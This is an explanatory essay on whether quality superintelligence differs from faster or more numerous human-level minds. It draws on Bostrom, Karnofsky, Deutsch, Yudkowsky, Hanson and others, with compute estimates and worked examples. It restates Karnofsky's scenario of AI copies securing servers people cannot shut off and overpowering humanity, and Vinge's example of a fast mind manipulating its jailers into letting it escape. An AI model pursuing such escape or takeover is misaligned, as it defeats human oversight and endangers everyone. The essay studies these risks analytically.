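# Is "quality superintelligence" distinct from faster or more numerous human-level minds?

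## Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence and what depends on the difference

Quality superintelligence is a mind that thinks far better than any human mind, rather than one that thinks the same way but faster, or one made up of very many human-level minds working together. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in chapter 3 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He uses "superintelligence" for any intellect that greatly outperforms the best current human minds across many very general domains. This definition excludes chess programs and calculators but still covers very different systems, so he divides it into these three kinds. Whether quality superintelligence is really separate from the other two is an open question, because enough copies of an ordinary mind, running fast enough, might be able to do whatever the better mind does.

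### The three kinds and their reach

A speed superintelligence can do all that a human intellect can do, but faster by several orders of magnitude. Bostrom's example is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a brain detailed enough to reproduce its thinking. Running at 10,000 times human speed, it would be no cleverer than the person whose brain it copied, but it could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

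A collective superintelligence is a system of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation. Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with our communications technology and a million times our population. If a scientist of Newton's or Einstein's calibre is born once in every ten billion people, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once.

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in some way other than speed. Bostrom admits that this notion is murky and explains it mostly by analogy. He suggests that humans might have been just another ape if they had lacked the mental machinery for complex language. A mind with a further faculty that gave it a comparable advantage over humans would be a quality superintelligence.

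The three kinds are not sharply separated. Bostrom thinks the inhabitants of MegaEarth could together become a quality superintelligence if they kept improving their communications until they worked as one large mind.

Bostrom compares the three kinds by their direct reach, meaning what a system can do itself, and their indirect reach, meaning what it can do by first building other systems. He considers their indirect reaches equal, since any superintelligence could in time develop the technology to create the other kinds. For example, a very fast mind that lacked some insight could try to design a mind that had it. Present-day humanity has the same indirect reach if people can eventually build a superintelligence, though any of the three kinds would create the others sooner than people could create the first.

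The three kinds are harder to rank by direct reach. Speed suits long chains of steps that must be done in order, while numbers suit jobs that can be split into parts or that benefit from many perspectives. Bostrom writes that quality superintelligence is "in some vague sense" the most capable, because it could solve problems that the other two, for practical purposes, could not. His support for this is fairly thin. He observes that an office building full of hacks could hardly have produced *In Search of Lost Time*, and infers that the gap between one great mind and many lesser ones will be even wider beyond the human range. The problems he has in mind have many interdependencies and no steps that can be verified separately. A loosely organised collective would fail to solve them, but he leaves open that a speed superintelligence might succeed.

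### Why speed and numbers are easier to compare than quality

Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book, compares the three kinds in her notes *Superintelligence 5* (2014). A baker can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones, and she asks how far the same is true of minds. She says that adding minds differs from speeding one up in three ways. More minds help only where the task divides into parts that people can work on at the same time, they bring communication overhead, and they never produce a single unit as fast as the sped-up mind.

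If a research project would take one person ten years, and a tenth of that work consists of steps that each depend on the one before, no number of helpers at human speed can finish it in under a year. A mind running a hundred times faster would finish in about five weeks. In Grace's smaller example, a person at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching in parallel find it only a little sooner than one.

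Grace concludes that a comparable speed intelligence can do anything a collective can, at least as well. She raises one counterexample, that groups bring together people with different knowledge and approaches, but answers that a single fast system could also try varied approaches one after another. Her answer seems right for a mind that can retrain itself quickly, but it is less convincing for an emulation of one particular person, who may keep the same blind spots even over a thousand subjective years.

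Speed can be measured as a multiple of human speed and numbers as a headcount, but it is not obvious what it would mean to multiply the quality of a mind by ten. Grace's reason is that there are several different ways to improve a mind, with no common unit among them. It is also unclear how a measure such as IQ would translate into performance, even on her fact-finding task. In practice, one can recognise quality only by finding something that the better mind does and the others cannot.

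### The substitution test

That suggests testing whether human-level minds, with a feasible amount of added speed and copies, could match something the better mind does. A human-level mind here is a biological or artificial mind about as able as a single person across most cognitive tasks. This substitution test must be limited to direct reach, meaning what the minds can do without first designing a better mind and handing it the problem. If that were allowed, then on Bostrom's account they would always pass eventually, and the test could not distinguish quality from speed and numbers.

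Someone who says that quality is distinct, and that human-level minds would fail the test, may mean any of three things:

- Impossible in principle: human-level minds could never get there, however long they worked and however many they were.
- Unaffordable in practice: they could get there, but only at a cost in time, hardware or energy that nobody could pay.
- Impossible to understand: people could not grasp the result even with the finished work in front of them.

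These readings are not equivalent. Anyone could in principle open a lock with a forty-digit combination by trying every number, but a billion people each making a billion attempts a second since the Big Bang would have tried less than a ten-thousandth of the possibilities. Anyone could understand the answer once it was found. By contrast, a large team might check every line of a million-page proof and confirm the theorem without any member understanding why it is true.

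Bostrom's wording shifts among all three claims. "For all practical purposes" suggests that the obstacle is the resources needed. Elsewhere he expects some problems to defeat any collective of unenhanced humans, however large, which is closer to saying that such a collective couldn't solve them even in principle. He also speculates about concepts too deep or complicated for people to discover or use. Evidence for one of these claims need not support the others.

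### Karnofsky's argument that numbers are dangerous enough

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that the danger from AI does not depend on quality superintelligence. He sets aside whether AI systems would want to harm people and asks whether they could overthrow humanity with no more than human ability if they coordinated to do so.

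The argument starts from a system that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so when training ends, its developer already has enough hardware to run a great many copies. The copies can earn money to rent more machines and research how to run more copies on the same machines, so the population grows into the billions. At some point, perhaps with the help of human allies, they secure servers that people cannot switch off, and then build up the means to overpower everyone else. Karnofsky thinks that a population of this size with human-like skills, bent on disempowering humanity, is already a "civilization-level problem". He described the prospect as an AI "population explosion" in a 2023 interview, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, by Robert Wiblin and Keiran Harris.

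His estimate of the starting population adapts figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra on the computing needs of human-level AI. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, which is about 300 million years, or about 300 million copies for one year. That many copies would be more than a thousand times the staff of Google and roughly 6% of the world's working-age population.

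How does this look against hardware that exists? No known training run comes near 10³⁰ FLOP. The research group Epoch AI puts the largest one, for xAI's model Grok 4, at about 5×10²⁶, which is 2,000 times less. But a developer can also use machines that took no part in the training. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, a standard Nvidia data-centre chip that performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A single large data centre, the New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for Anthropic, matches about 700,000 of them. At Karnofsky's running cost that gives:

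| Hardware | Copies of a human-level mind |
|---|---|
| Karnofsky's assumed training run (10³⁰ FLOP) | about 300 million, for a year |
| Grok 4's training run (5×10²⁶ FLOP) | about 160,000, for a year |
| New Carlisle data centre | about 7 million at once |
| All AI chips in the world | about 170 million at once |

These counts assume that every chip runs at full capacity, so the real numbers would be lower. They also depend on how much computing power each copy needs, which nobody knows. Karnofsky chose a figure about ten times below Cotra's central estimate, and using her figure shrinks the three rows for existing hardware tenfold. A single company also couldn't use the whole world's stock of chips, since much of it lies outside the top laboratories, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. For a single developer today, a few million copies is therefore a more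 defensible number than several hundred million. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* similarly estimates that existing data centres could match the output of millions of competent engineers if models worked at that level.

The gap may not last, because the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP would come a little under five years after Grok 4's, well before the 2036 date Karnofsky assumed.

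The number of copies can grow faster than the hardware, because developers also find ways to run a model of given ability with less computing power. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that the AI "population" could grow about 25-fold a year. That figure multiplies a 2.5-fold yearly growth in computing power by a tenfold gain in efficiency. The hardware figure is consistent with *Our latest work* (November 2026), in which Epoch AI reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year and the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. The efficiency figure is less certain. Genewein and colleagues use a conservative threefold yearly gain for running models. Combining that with Epoch AI's two growth rates gives a population growth of eightfold to fourteenfold a year. Even at eightfold,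 the population would grow 25-fold in about nineteen months instead of twelve.

So hundreds of millions of copies are plausible within a few years of human-level AI, if not on the first day, but their numbers might not give them power. *Some thoughts on "AI could defeat all of us combined"*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Karnofsky assumes the copies would coordinate fluidly, perhaps better than any human population could. This is a real gap in his argument, since smooth coordination among so many minds would itself be a superhuman achievement. Bostrom would reply that identical copies with a common goal avoid most of the conflicts of interest that hamper human organisations. Another post, *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, doubts that anyone could manage so many new workers within a year or find broad uses for them, but also holds that Karnofsky's conclusion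 does not need such large numbers. That seems correct, because to threaten humanity the copies only have to rival what people can do together, and nothing in the argument requires them to solve a problem that people could not.

### Ceilings, takeoff and a definition that avoids the question

If Karnofsky is right, the question of quality matters less to whether advanced AI is dangerous than to how capable it can become and how quickly. How capable it can become depends on its capability ceiling, the most that a given kind of mind could achieve no matter how long it ran or how many copies there were. Individual AI systems might stop improving near human level. Genewein and colleagues discuss one possible reason, their co-author Alexander Lerchner's hypothesis that systems trained on human concepts cannot form fundamentally new ones. If speed and copies can substitute for quality, such a plateau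 would hardly matter, because adding chips would keep making AI more capable until it reached physical or logical limits. Otherwise, AI could not solve some problems until someone found a way to build a better mind.

The same issue arises in takeoff, the passage from human-level AI to AI far beyond it. *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, gives Bostrom's formula, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimization power (the effort going into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (the system's resistance to improvement). A 25-fold increase in AI researchers raises the effort 25-fold only if the work needs additional human-level researchers. 80,000 Hours describes one camp that expects AI research by AI to produce an explosion of capability within 3 to 12 months, and another that expects chips and robots to drive a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years. The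 faster scenario depends on whether doubling the research effort at least doubles the quality of the algorithms, which estimates from past research don't settle.

An abrupt takeoff does not require better-than-human quality of thought, either. A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* argued that an AI may have ample speed, memory and copies while its quality of thought is still below ours. It would then become superintelligent as soon as that quality reached the human level.

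Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence in a way that leaves these questions open. They use "AGI" for a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence must reliably outperform, on virtually all tasks, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and it must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. They explain that they set the bar this high to avoid having to distinguish precisely between individuals and collectives, since one superintelligence may consist of millions of instances. Limiting the experts to 2010 technology prevents them from winning by building a superintelligence first, so the comparison covers only direct reach.

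Thirty thousand experts working for ten years put in 300,000 years of labour, and the seven million copies in the table would match that total in about two weeks. But the copies may have the ability of a median person rather than an expert. And if even a fifth of the ten years consists of steps that have to be done in order, copies working at human speed would need at least two years and miss the time limit. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person, would amount to superintelligence. They regard it as unresolved how many kinds of problem such groups can handle, and whether those include most of research and development or only a narrow set of tasks that divide well.

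## Arguments from theory: universal computation, search and the measurement of intelligence

### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, denies that any mind could understand things that people never could. His argument in chapter 3 of *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) answers the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who speculated that parts of reality may be beyond human brains in the way that quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. It runs as follows:

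1. Any limit on what people can understand is either a limit of speed and memory or a limit of some other sort.
2. If it is one of speed and memory, people can remove it with computers, just as they have long used pencil and paper. Brains and computers are both universal, meaning that either can run any program the other can, given enough time and memory.
3. If it is of some other sort, part of the world is inexplicable. Deutsch rejects this as no better than an appeal to the supernatural.
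4. So people can understand whatever can be understood.

Deutsch guesses that a true AI would also be a general-purpose explainer, and therefore a person with the same explanatory range as any other. If he is right, human-level minds could pass the substitution test in principle, and the answer would not be beyond their understanding. They could still fail if the work required too many resources.

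In the interview *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed Deutsch on several of these steps. Deutsch raised the idea that an alien brain might contain special hardware for concepts that we lack. He answered that any such part would exchange signals with the rest of the brain, so a device that computed the same signals could replace it. Patel then pointed out that more than a fifth of American adults struggle with tasks like finding the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch thinks the obstacle for nearly all of them is missing software, which they could acquire much as his relatives learned new languages after being forced to migrate. He also guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind after intricate changes to its neurons.

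The ape example seems to weaken Deutsch's argument. If the same brain could run either mind, apes and humans differ in their programs, and a difference in program that determines what a mind can do is very close to what Bostrom means by quality. Deutsch is then claiming that people could acquire any better program. That may be true, but acquiring one the way people learn a language is very different from acquiring one by having one's neurons rearranged. Someone who needs their neurons rearranged has to build a better mind first, which is indirect reach and doesn't count in the substitution test.

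Patel also asked what could prove Deutsch wrong. Deutsch answered that no experiment could, because the theory is philosophical, but that anyone who proposes a limit must explain why it exists. Mathematics does have some limits. For example, almost all mathematical propositions are undecidable, so no procedure can settle them. Deutsch argues that even if a law of physics contained an undecidable function, people could still write the law down and study its properties, though they could not calculate all its predictions.

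### What universality leaves out

Unlike a brain, a universal computer has unlimited memory. In his *Wired* essay *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) objects that all computers are equivalent only if one ignores time and storage. Deutsch concedes this. He told Patel that some travelling-salesman problems, which ask for the shortest route through a list of cities, would take people longer than the age of the universe to solve. But he argues that people can keep adding speed and memory until they match any other being.

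But writing down forty interacting facts gives only limited help to someone who must weigh them all at once. Memory could be added inside the brain instead, but the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, observes that the artificial part would then dominate and eventually make the biological part superfluous. It would be odd to describe the result as a human mind keeping up.

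Carrying out a computation is also different from understanding it. *Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) lists things that narrow AI systems can do and people cannot, such as telling from a photograph of the retina whether someone smokes. Given enough time, a person could do such a system's calculations by hand and get the right answer, but would still see no sign of smoking in the photograph.

Deutsch treats the ability to explain as more than the ability to compute, so the universality of computers does little to support his conclusion about understanding. That conclusion rests almost entirely on step 3, where he moves from "no human could understand this" to "this has no explanation". He dismisses the possibility that some other kind of mind could explain it, because one could say the same of any unsolved problem. This is good advice for scientists, who gain nothing by assuming that a problem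 is hopeless, but it isn't evidence that humans can solve every problem.

The limited evidence gives him some support. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the risks of advanced AI, gives an example in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Someone in 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner could not have told that it would cool a house, because nobody then knew how the pressure of a gas relates to its temperature. A patient teacher could have explained it to that person, but not to a chimpanzee. Chess grandmasters have likewise learned ideas from the program AlphaZero. It remains unresolved whether people could be taught the ideas of a much better mind, as the person from 1517 could be taught ours, or whether those ideas would be beyond them, as ours are beyond the chimpanzee.

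### How much speed can buy

Even if Deutsch is right about what is possible in principle, the computation required may be out of reach. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a task takes a fixed number of steps and a mind finds out whether a plan works only at the end. One mind weighs 10 options at each step because it cannot tell which are hopeless. A better judge immediately recognizes 7 of them as hopeless and weighs only the other 3.

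In the next case, the first mind runs a million times faster. A speedup of at least that much is physically possible, according to a footnote in *Superintelligence* quoted in MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, because light travels more than a million times faster than nerve signals and transistors switch more than a million times faster than neurons fire.

| Steps in the plan | Plans the faster mind examines | Plans the better judge examines | Who finishes first |
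|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 million | 729 | The faster mind, about 730 times sooner |
| 12 | 10¹² | 531,441 | The better judge, about twice as soon |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | about 3.5 billion | The better judge, about 29,000 times sooner |
| 30 | 10³⁰ | about 2×10¹⁴ | The better judge, about 5 billion times sooner |

At 12 steps the speed-up nearly closes the gap. But each further step multiplies the gap by more than three, so any fixed speed-up soon falls short. Even a million copies of the faster mind, sharing the work perfectly, would only move the break-even point from between 11 and 12 steps to about 23.

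The result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that feedback comes only at the end. If the faster mind could check each step separately, it would need at most 200 trials for a 20-step plan, and judgement would hardly matter. This is why Bostrom's examples of problems for quality superintelligence have no steps that can be checked separately. The second assumption is that the better judge never discards the right option. A judge who kept it 95% of the time at each step would lose the right 20-step plan nearly two-thirds of the time.

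The faster mind might also use its time to improve its judgement. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, responding to Bostrom, objected that running faster only saves time. MIRI replied that saving time matters a great deal, because a million-fold speed-up turns one day into about 2,700 years of thought. Whether the mind would develop better judgement in that time or repeat the same mistakes depends on how well it can learn.

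Real problems seem to resemble the longer plans in the table. Genewein and colleagues describe learning as a search through hypotheses and planning as a search through possible futures, so in theory more computing power always yields more intelligence. In practice, they write, adding computing power to brute-force search fails in virtually every domain that isn't a toy, including chess. Breakthroughs have come from searching more efficiently, with better starting assumptions and better estimates of which positions are promising. But an assumption that rules out bad answers may also rule out good ones, and extra computing power cannot bring those back. Genewein and colleagues list as an open question whether more computing power and better algorithms are sharply different or can substitute for each other.

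### Why speed and intelligence are hard to separate

Hutter doubts that anyone can draw a clear line between speed and intelligence. If an agent and its environment speed up equally, their interaction stays the same. If only the agent speeds up, it has more time to think about each observation and should make better decisions, so an observer in the environment would judge it more intelligent. But a program that gives the same answers as another, only sooner, does not seem any smarter. Hutter also points out that people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster.

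His examples suggest that greater speed produces better quality thinking when there is a deadline and the mind's decisions improve with more computation. Many algorithms improve with more computation only up to a point. Hutter notes that some planning methods reach the best possible answer if they run long enough, but tend to level off below it on realistic learning problems.

An outside observer could distinguish pure speed from better judgement by looking at many tasks of different lengths, but not by looking at one. Pure speed shortens every task by the same factor, while better judgement may barely affect a six-step plan yet make a thirty-step plan feasible for the first time.

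### Whether minds can be ranked

Some critics reject the idea that one mind can be better than another overall. Kelly argues that intelligence consists of many types of thinking, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, but its other mental abilities are weaker than ours. He adds that engineers always face trade-offs, and expects no single machine to do everything better than we do.

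*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), answers with an example from baseball. Playing centre field takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting, but every major-league centre fielder is far better than the essay's author at all of them. One mind could likewise exceed another in every ability. Trade-offs between abilities don't rule this out, because they limit what a designer can do with fixed resources, and an AI may have far more hardware than a brain. Bostrom doesn't need a single scale of intelligence either, and suggests that one could represent a mind's abilities as a surface in many dimensions.

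Kelly grants most of what matters for the substitution test. He expects that we will need to invent a new mode of thought to solve some of the hardest problems in science, though he prefers to call the resulting minds different rather than smarter. If such a mind solved problems that no affordable number of human-level minds could, it would count as a quality superintelligence on those problems, whether we called it different or smarter.

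François Chollet, the creator of the Keras deep-learning library, raised another objection in his essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argues that intelligence is always tied to a situation, and that a brain is one part of a system that includes a body, other people and a culture. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes his summary that the environment, not the brain, is currently the bottleneck. Chollet also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems.

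The theorem is true but does not show much here. It gives equal weight to every possible problem, including worlds in which a thousand heads in a row tell you nothing about the next toss. MIRI explains the difference with methods for predicting a sequence of coin tosses:

- One method always gives heads a 73% chance. It works only for a coin with exactly that bias.
- Laplace's rule of succession gives heads a chance of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. It can learn the bias of any coin.
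- A person can also spot an order such as heads, tails, tails, repeated. Laplace's rule would only settle on a one-third chance of heads each time.
- Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that no real computer can run, considers every program that might have produced the sequence and favours the shorter ones.

In a world with regularities, each of these methods is more general than the one before. The example also contains a clear case of quality that speed cannot replace. A million copies of Laplace's rule, each running a million times faster, would still give heads a one-third chance, because the rule uses only the totals. Deutsch could fairly reply that people can invent other rules. Still, the example shows that human-level minds would need to find a better method, and that running the old one for longer might achieve nothing.

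Hutter and Shane Legg turned this notion of generality into a measure. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and give an agent π the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

The sum runs over every computable environment μ. V is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates μ, so simpler environments get more weight. The result lies between 0 and 1. A theoretical agent called AIXI, which plans using Solomonoff induction, has the highest possible score.

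This answers the complaint that a many-sided ability can't have a single ranking, but the measure has drawbacks. Nobody can compute the score, even for a person. Two agents with similar scores may be good at very different things, as Genewein and colleagues acknowledge, and critics can object that an average over all computable worlds is not what matters in ours. The measure also doesn't count how long an agent takes to decide, so a faster program that gives the same answers gets the same score. Υ therefore separates quality from speed only by leaving out the deadlines that make speed useful.

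### Chollet's later view and the ARC-AGI tests

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which Yampolskiy quotes at length, Chollet accepts that the problems of our universe are not the uniform mixture that the theorem assumes, but he still considers human intelligence specialised. People are poor at multiplying ten-digit numbers in their heads and at thinking in four dimensions. They are quite good at finding short routes through a set of cities, but at finding the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest possible rules. Chollet sees no reason to assume that people are as efficient as a mind can be. He writes that a system could generalise better than people or across a wider range of tasks, which allows for a mind of higher quality than ours.

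How much higher is less clear. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes and largely disputes a post in which Chollet describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper bound. Chollet compares improving it to making a ball rounder, where further work eventually hardly matters. If people were already near that point, AI could gain a lot from speed and memory but little from quality. Hutter doubts that people are close to optimal and sees no good argument that they are, but he cannot rule it out.

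Chollet's ARC-AGI tests measure how well a system solves unfamiliar puzzles. Genewein and colleagues see a growing need for such tests, because AI models are quickly approaching human-level scores on hard tests of expert knowledge, programming and mathematics.

Matching people on ARC-AGI shows that a system can handle novelty, but not that it thinks better than people do. Chollet notes in the 2019 paper that intelligence tests contain only tasks that people can perform, and a test that uses people as its standard has the same limit. Because it contains no problems that only a better mind could solve, a system far beyond human level could not score much higher than one that only equalled people.

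Genewein and colleagues expect comparisons with people to become uninformative as AI passes human level. They suggest letting systems compete directly, as chess programs do, or having AI generate the tasks that best distinguish two systems. They also point to SuperARC, an extension of Chollet's tests that generates puzzles at chosen levels of complexity, so difficulty need not stop at human level. Such tests could show that one system is better than another, but to show that it is better in quality, testers would also have to give the weaker system more time and more copies.

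### Limits on any mind

Kelly asks why humans could not already be at the maximum of intelligence, given that nothing else in physics is infinite. No one disputes that every mind has limits. Genewein and colleagues list limits from physics, logic and computational complexity, as well as the time real-world events take, the difficulty of rearranging matter, and incomplete knowledge. When Patel asked about the finite amount of matter in the universe, Deutsch replied that cosmological theories change about every decade, and that even if such a limit were real, it would come from the universe and not from human hardware. None of this places the maximum near human level, but some of these limits leave much more room for better thinking than others.

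Some limits of logic and physics apply to every mind, however intelligent. No mind can write a program that correctly decides, for every other program, whether that program will ever stop. A better mind also can't change the speed of light or the least energy needed to erase a bit of information, although it may need fewer operations to reach the same result.

Of these theoretical arguments, computational complexity leaves the most room for a distinct quality superintelligence. If a problem consists of yes-or-no choices and the only method is to try every combination, a million-fold speed-up allows only about 20 more choices. But such limits usually describe the worst case, and good approximations often take far less computation. For instance, no AI will play provably perfect chess, yet existing programs play superbly. Finding such an approximation depends more on insight than on speed. Genewein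 and colleagues warn that for many problems nobody can know in advance whether a good approximation exists, so we cannot tell from theory alone how far better thinking would go.

When progress has to wait for experiments, better judgement helps more than faster thinking. Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that a lack of intelligence is all that holds progress back. Cells grow at their own pace, and physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a disease has 1,000 possible explanations and each experiment takes a month. Testing them one at a time could take 83 years, however fast the researchers think. Researchers who could design each experiment to rule out half of the remaining explanations would finish in ten months. A thousand laboratories working in parallel would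 finish in one month, so more laboratories can still make up for weaker judgement where experiments are cheap, but hardly where each one needs its own collider.

This advantage also has a limit. No prediction method makes fewer errors from the same observations than Solomonoff induction, averaged over all computable worlds with simpler ones given more weight. Nobody knows how far people fall short of that limit. A mind that reached it could improve further only by collecting more data, and it would need better instruments to forecast something like the weather, where small measurement errors grow quickly.

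## Evidence from animals, human experts and research communities

### Trained animals and fast dogs

Animals provide the clearest examples of minds that extra time does not seem to help. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2017) discusses two kinds of example that Bostrom uses to illustrate quality. Animals fail to acquire human abilities even with intensive training, and some people lack an ability that most others have, as when autism impairs social functioning. In Sotala's reading, these minds have the same opportunities to observe and learn as everyone else, but cannot use what they observe to predict which actions will work. A higher-quality mind would then learn to predict well from less data.

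The human example supports less than the animal one. An autistic person may think as quickly as anyone and be exceptionally good at other things, so the example shows only that a mind can lack one faculty without being worse overall. It isn't evidence for or against the existence of faculties that all people lack.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of a dog's life. He called a faster human-equivalent mind "weak superhumanity", and contrasted it with a "strong" kind that he found hard to describe. Even the weak kind worried him, because he argued that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the jailers could eventually offer them helpful advice that happened to lead to escape. But he guessed that such a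 mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which at that speed is more than 50,000 years of thought.

Vinge added that a dog's mind might do better if someone cleverly rewired it before speeding it up, but like Deutsch's rewired ape, it would then be a better mind and not just a faster one.

A dog would almost certainly fail the substitution test against a person, however fast its mind ran and however many copies of it worked together. But a superintelligence may not differ from people in the way people differ from dogs. Deutsch would say that people have already crossed the only threshold that matters, because they can create explanations and dogs can't. Knowing what took our ancestors across that threshold would help us judge whether there could be another above us.

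### What made humans more capable than apes

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky infers that humans are more intelligent than chimpanzees mostly because their brains are better organised, or in his terms have better algorithms. Human brains are also about four times the size of chimpanzees', but natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly. If enlarging an ape-like brain had been enough, our ancestors would probably have become human much sooner.

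Yudkowsky also argues from the growth of the human brain, which uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If a mutation let the brain do the same work with slightly less energy, and additional thinking brought little benefit, evolution should have shrunk the brain to keep the saving. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so he concludes that better organisation must have made extra brain tissue more worthwhile. Similarly, cheaper light can lead people to spend more on lighting in total. If he is right, the effects of hardware and quality multiply, so adding hardware to a good design achieves more than adding it to a poor one. He admits that this argument is very weak evidence of how large the effect is.

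None of this is enough to explain the moon landing, because people also outnumber chimpanzees and communicate far better. The more of our success we attribute to numbers and writing, the less we can attribute to individual brains. Yudkowsky sets out at length the resulting objection that our ancestors may have crossed a threshold once, when they began to accumulate knowledge across generations, and that a still better brain might bring no comparable gain.

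His first answer is that culture and brains depend on each other. He thinks chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly from one brain to another would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. His second answer is that people may be barely over the threshold, since we can't copy a skill from one head to another or duplicate an Einstein. He grants that the first 1% of knowledge-sharing might be worth more than all the rest. But the printing press came long after speech and writing and seems to have brought larger returns than either, which is hard to explain if there was only one threshold.

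Another version of the objection is that people crossed a threshold of generality and can now think about anything thinkable. This is close to Deutsch's position, and Yudkowsky considers it much weaker. He points out that many people have tried and failed to learn linear algebra, and argues that simulating a great mathematician by hand wouldn't teach it to them, just as it wouldn't teach it to an immortal mouse.

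The example of the telepathic chimpanzees is persuasive, though nobody can run the experiment. It suggests that culture alone could not have made up for an ape's brain, but not that a brain better than ours would make another large difference. Yudkowsky supports that second claim with a more general argument. Our species is young, its brains evolved for tasks quite unlike programming, and most of us can't multiply two three-digit numbers in our heads. It would be a strange coincidence if evolution had stopped exactly at the last important threshold.

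### Hanson's reply

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued about this history since late 2008, including in a live debate in 2011. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson, an economist who spent nine years as an AI researcher, lists fifteen reasons to doubt that one AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world (quoted in Muehlhauser 2016, *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*). Several concern our ancestors. He writes that human and primate brains differ only modestly, and that at first the difference only allowed faster innovation, without directly improving performance. In his view, people beat other primates mainly by sharing culture, and because sharing plausibly has a threshold, a small difference between brains could have had a very large effect.

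Hanson also compares brains to cities and economies, where the overall design matters less than "a mass of capable detail". He thinks many separate modules contribute to each mental task, which would explain why people who do well at one task tend to do well at others. On this view, there is no single general ability for a clever designer to find and improve.

Hanson does not seem to deny that minds differ in quality. In the same passage he describes a smarter AI as one "better able to do a wide range of mental tasks given fixed resources". That comes close to Bostrom's idea, since it concerns what a mind can do without more hardware. He also finds it plausible that machines will eventually surpass people at nearly every mental task. But he rejects the idea that one innovation, or a small set of them, could sharply raise ability across mental tasks in general. He expects superintelligence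 to come about as industry did, through thousands of inventions in thousands of places. Someone in the year 1000 who had heard that industry was coming might instead have pictured a single blacksmith forging it.

Hanson's list is brief, and Muehlhauser agreed with a reader that the works Hanson cites support his claims less strongly than his wording suggests. The argument from culture also seems to support the opposite view as well as Hanson's. If a modest change to a primate brain was enough to start cumulative culture, another modest change might start something else, and Hanson gives no reason why it couldn't.

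The argument from the mass of detail is better, but how far it favours gradual progress depends on how a system acquires the detail. Engineers once had to choose by hand which features of the data a program should use. Sotala points out that deep learning systems find many of these features themselves. One project's system might therefore learn in training what would otherwise take thousands of inventors to work out. Hanson could answer that rival projects can train systems too.

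### Two forecasts of takeoff

Their disagreement leads to different forecasts, which Yudkowsky explains by comparing AI to a pile of uranium. In such a pile, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron gives rise to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. For AI, k represents the return on effort that goes into improving minds:

- **Below 1:** each further gain costs exponentially more effort, so a million copies of a genius achieve only a little more than one. Yudkowsky knew of nobody who had defended this forecast at length.
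- **Slightly above 1:** AI gradually takes over more of the world's mental work, and economic growth speeds up as it does. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, though Hanson had not confirmed the description.
- **Well above 1:** one system improves its own software or obtains more hardware, becomes better at improving itself, and leaves everyone else behind.

The speed of growth also depends on how long each round takes. In the first artificial chain reaction, in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge after a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had given the same k on their own, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, each round of improvement would take less time for an AI that rewrites its software than for one that must wait for new chip factories.

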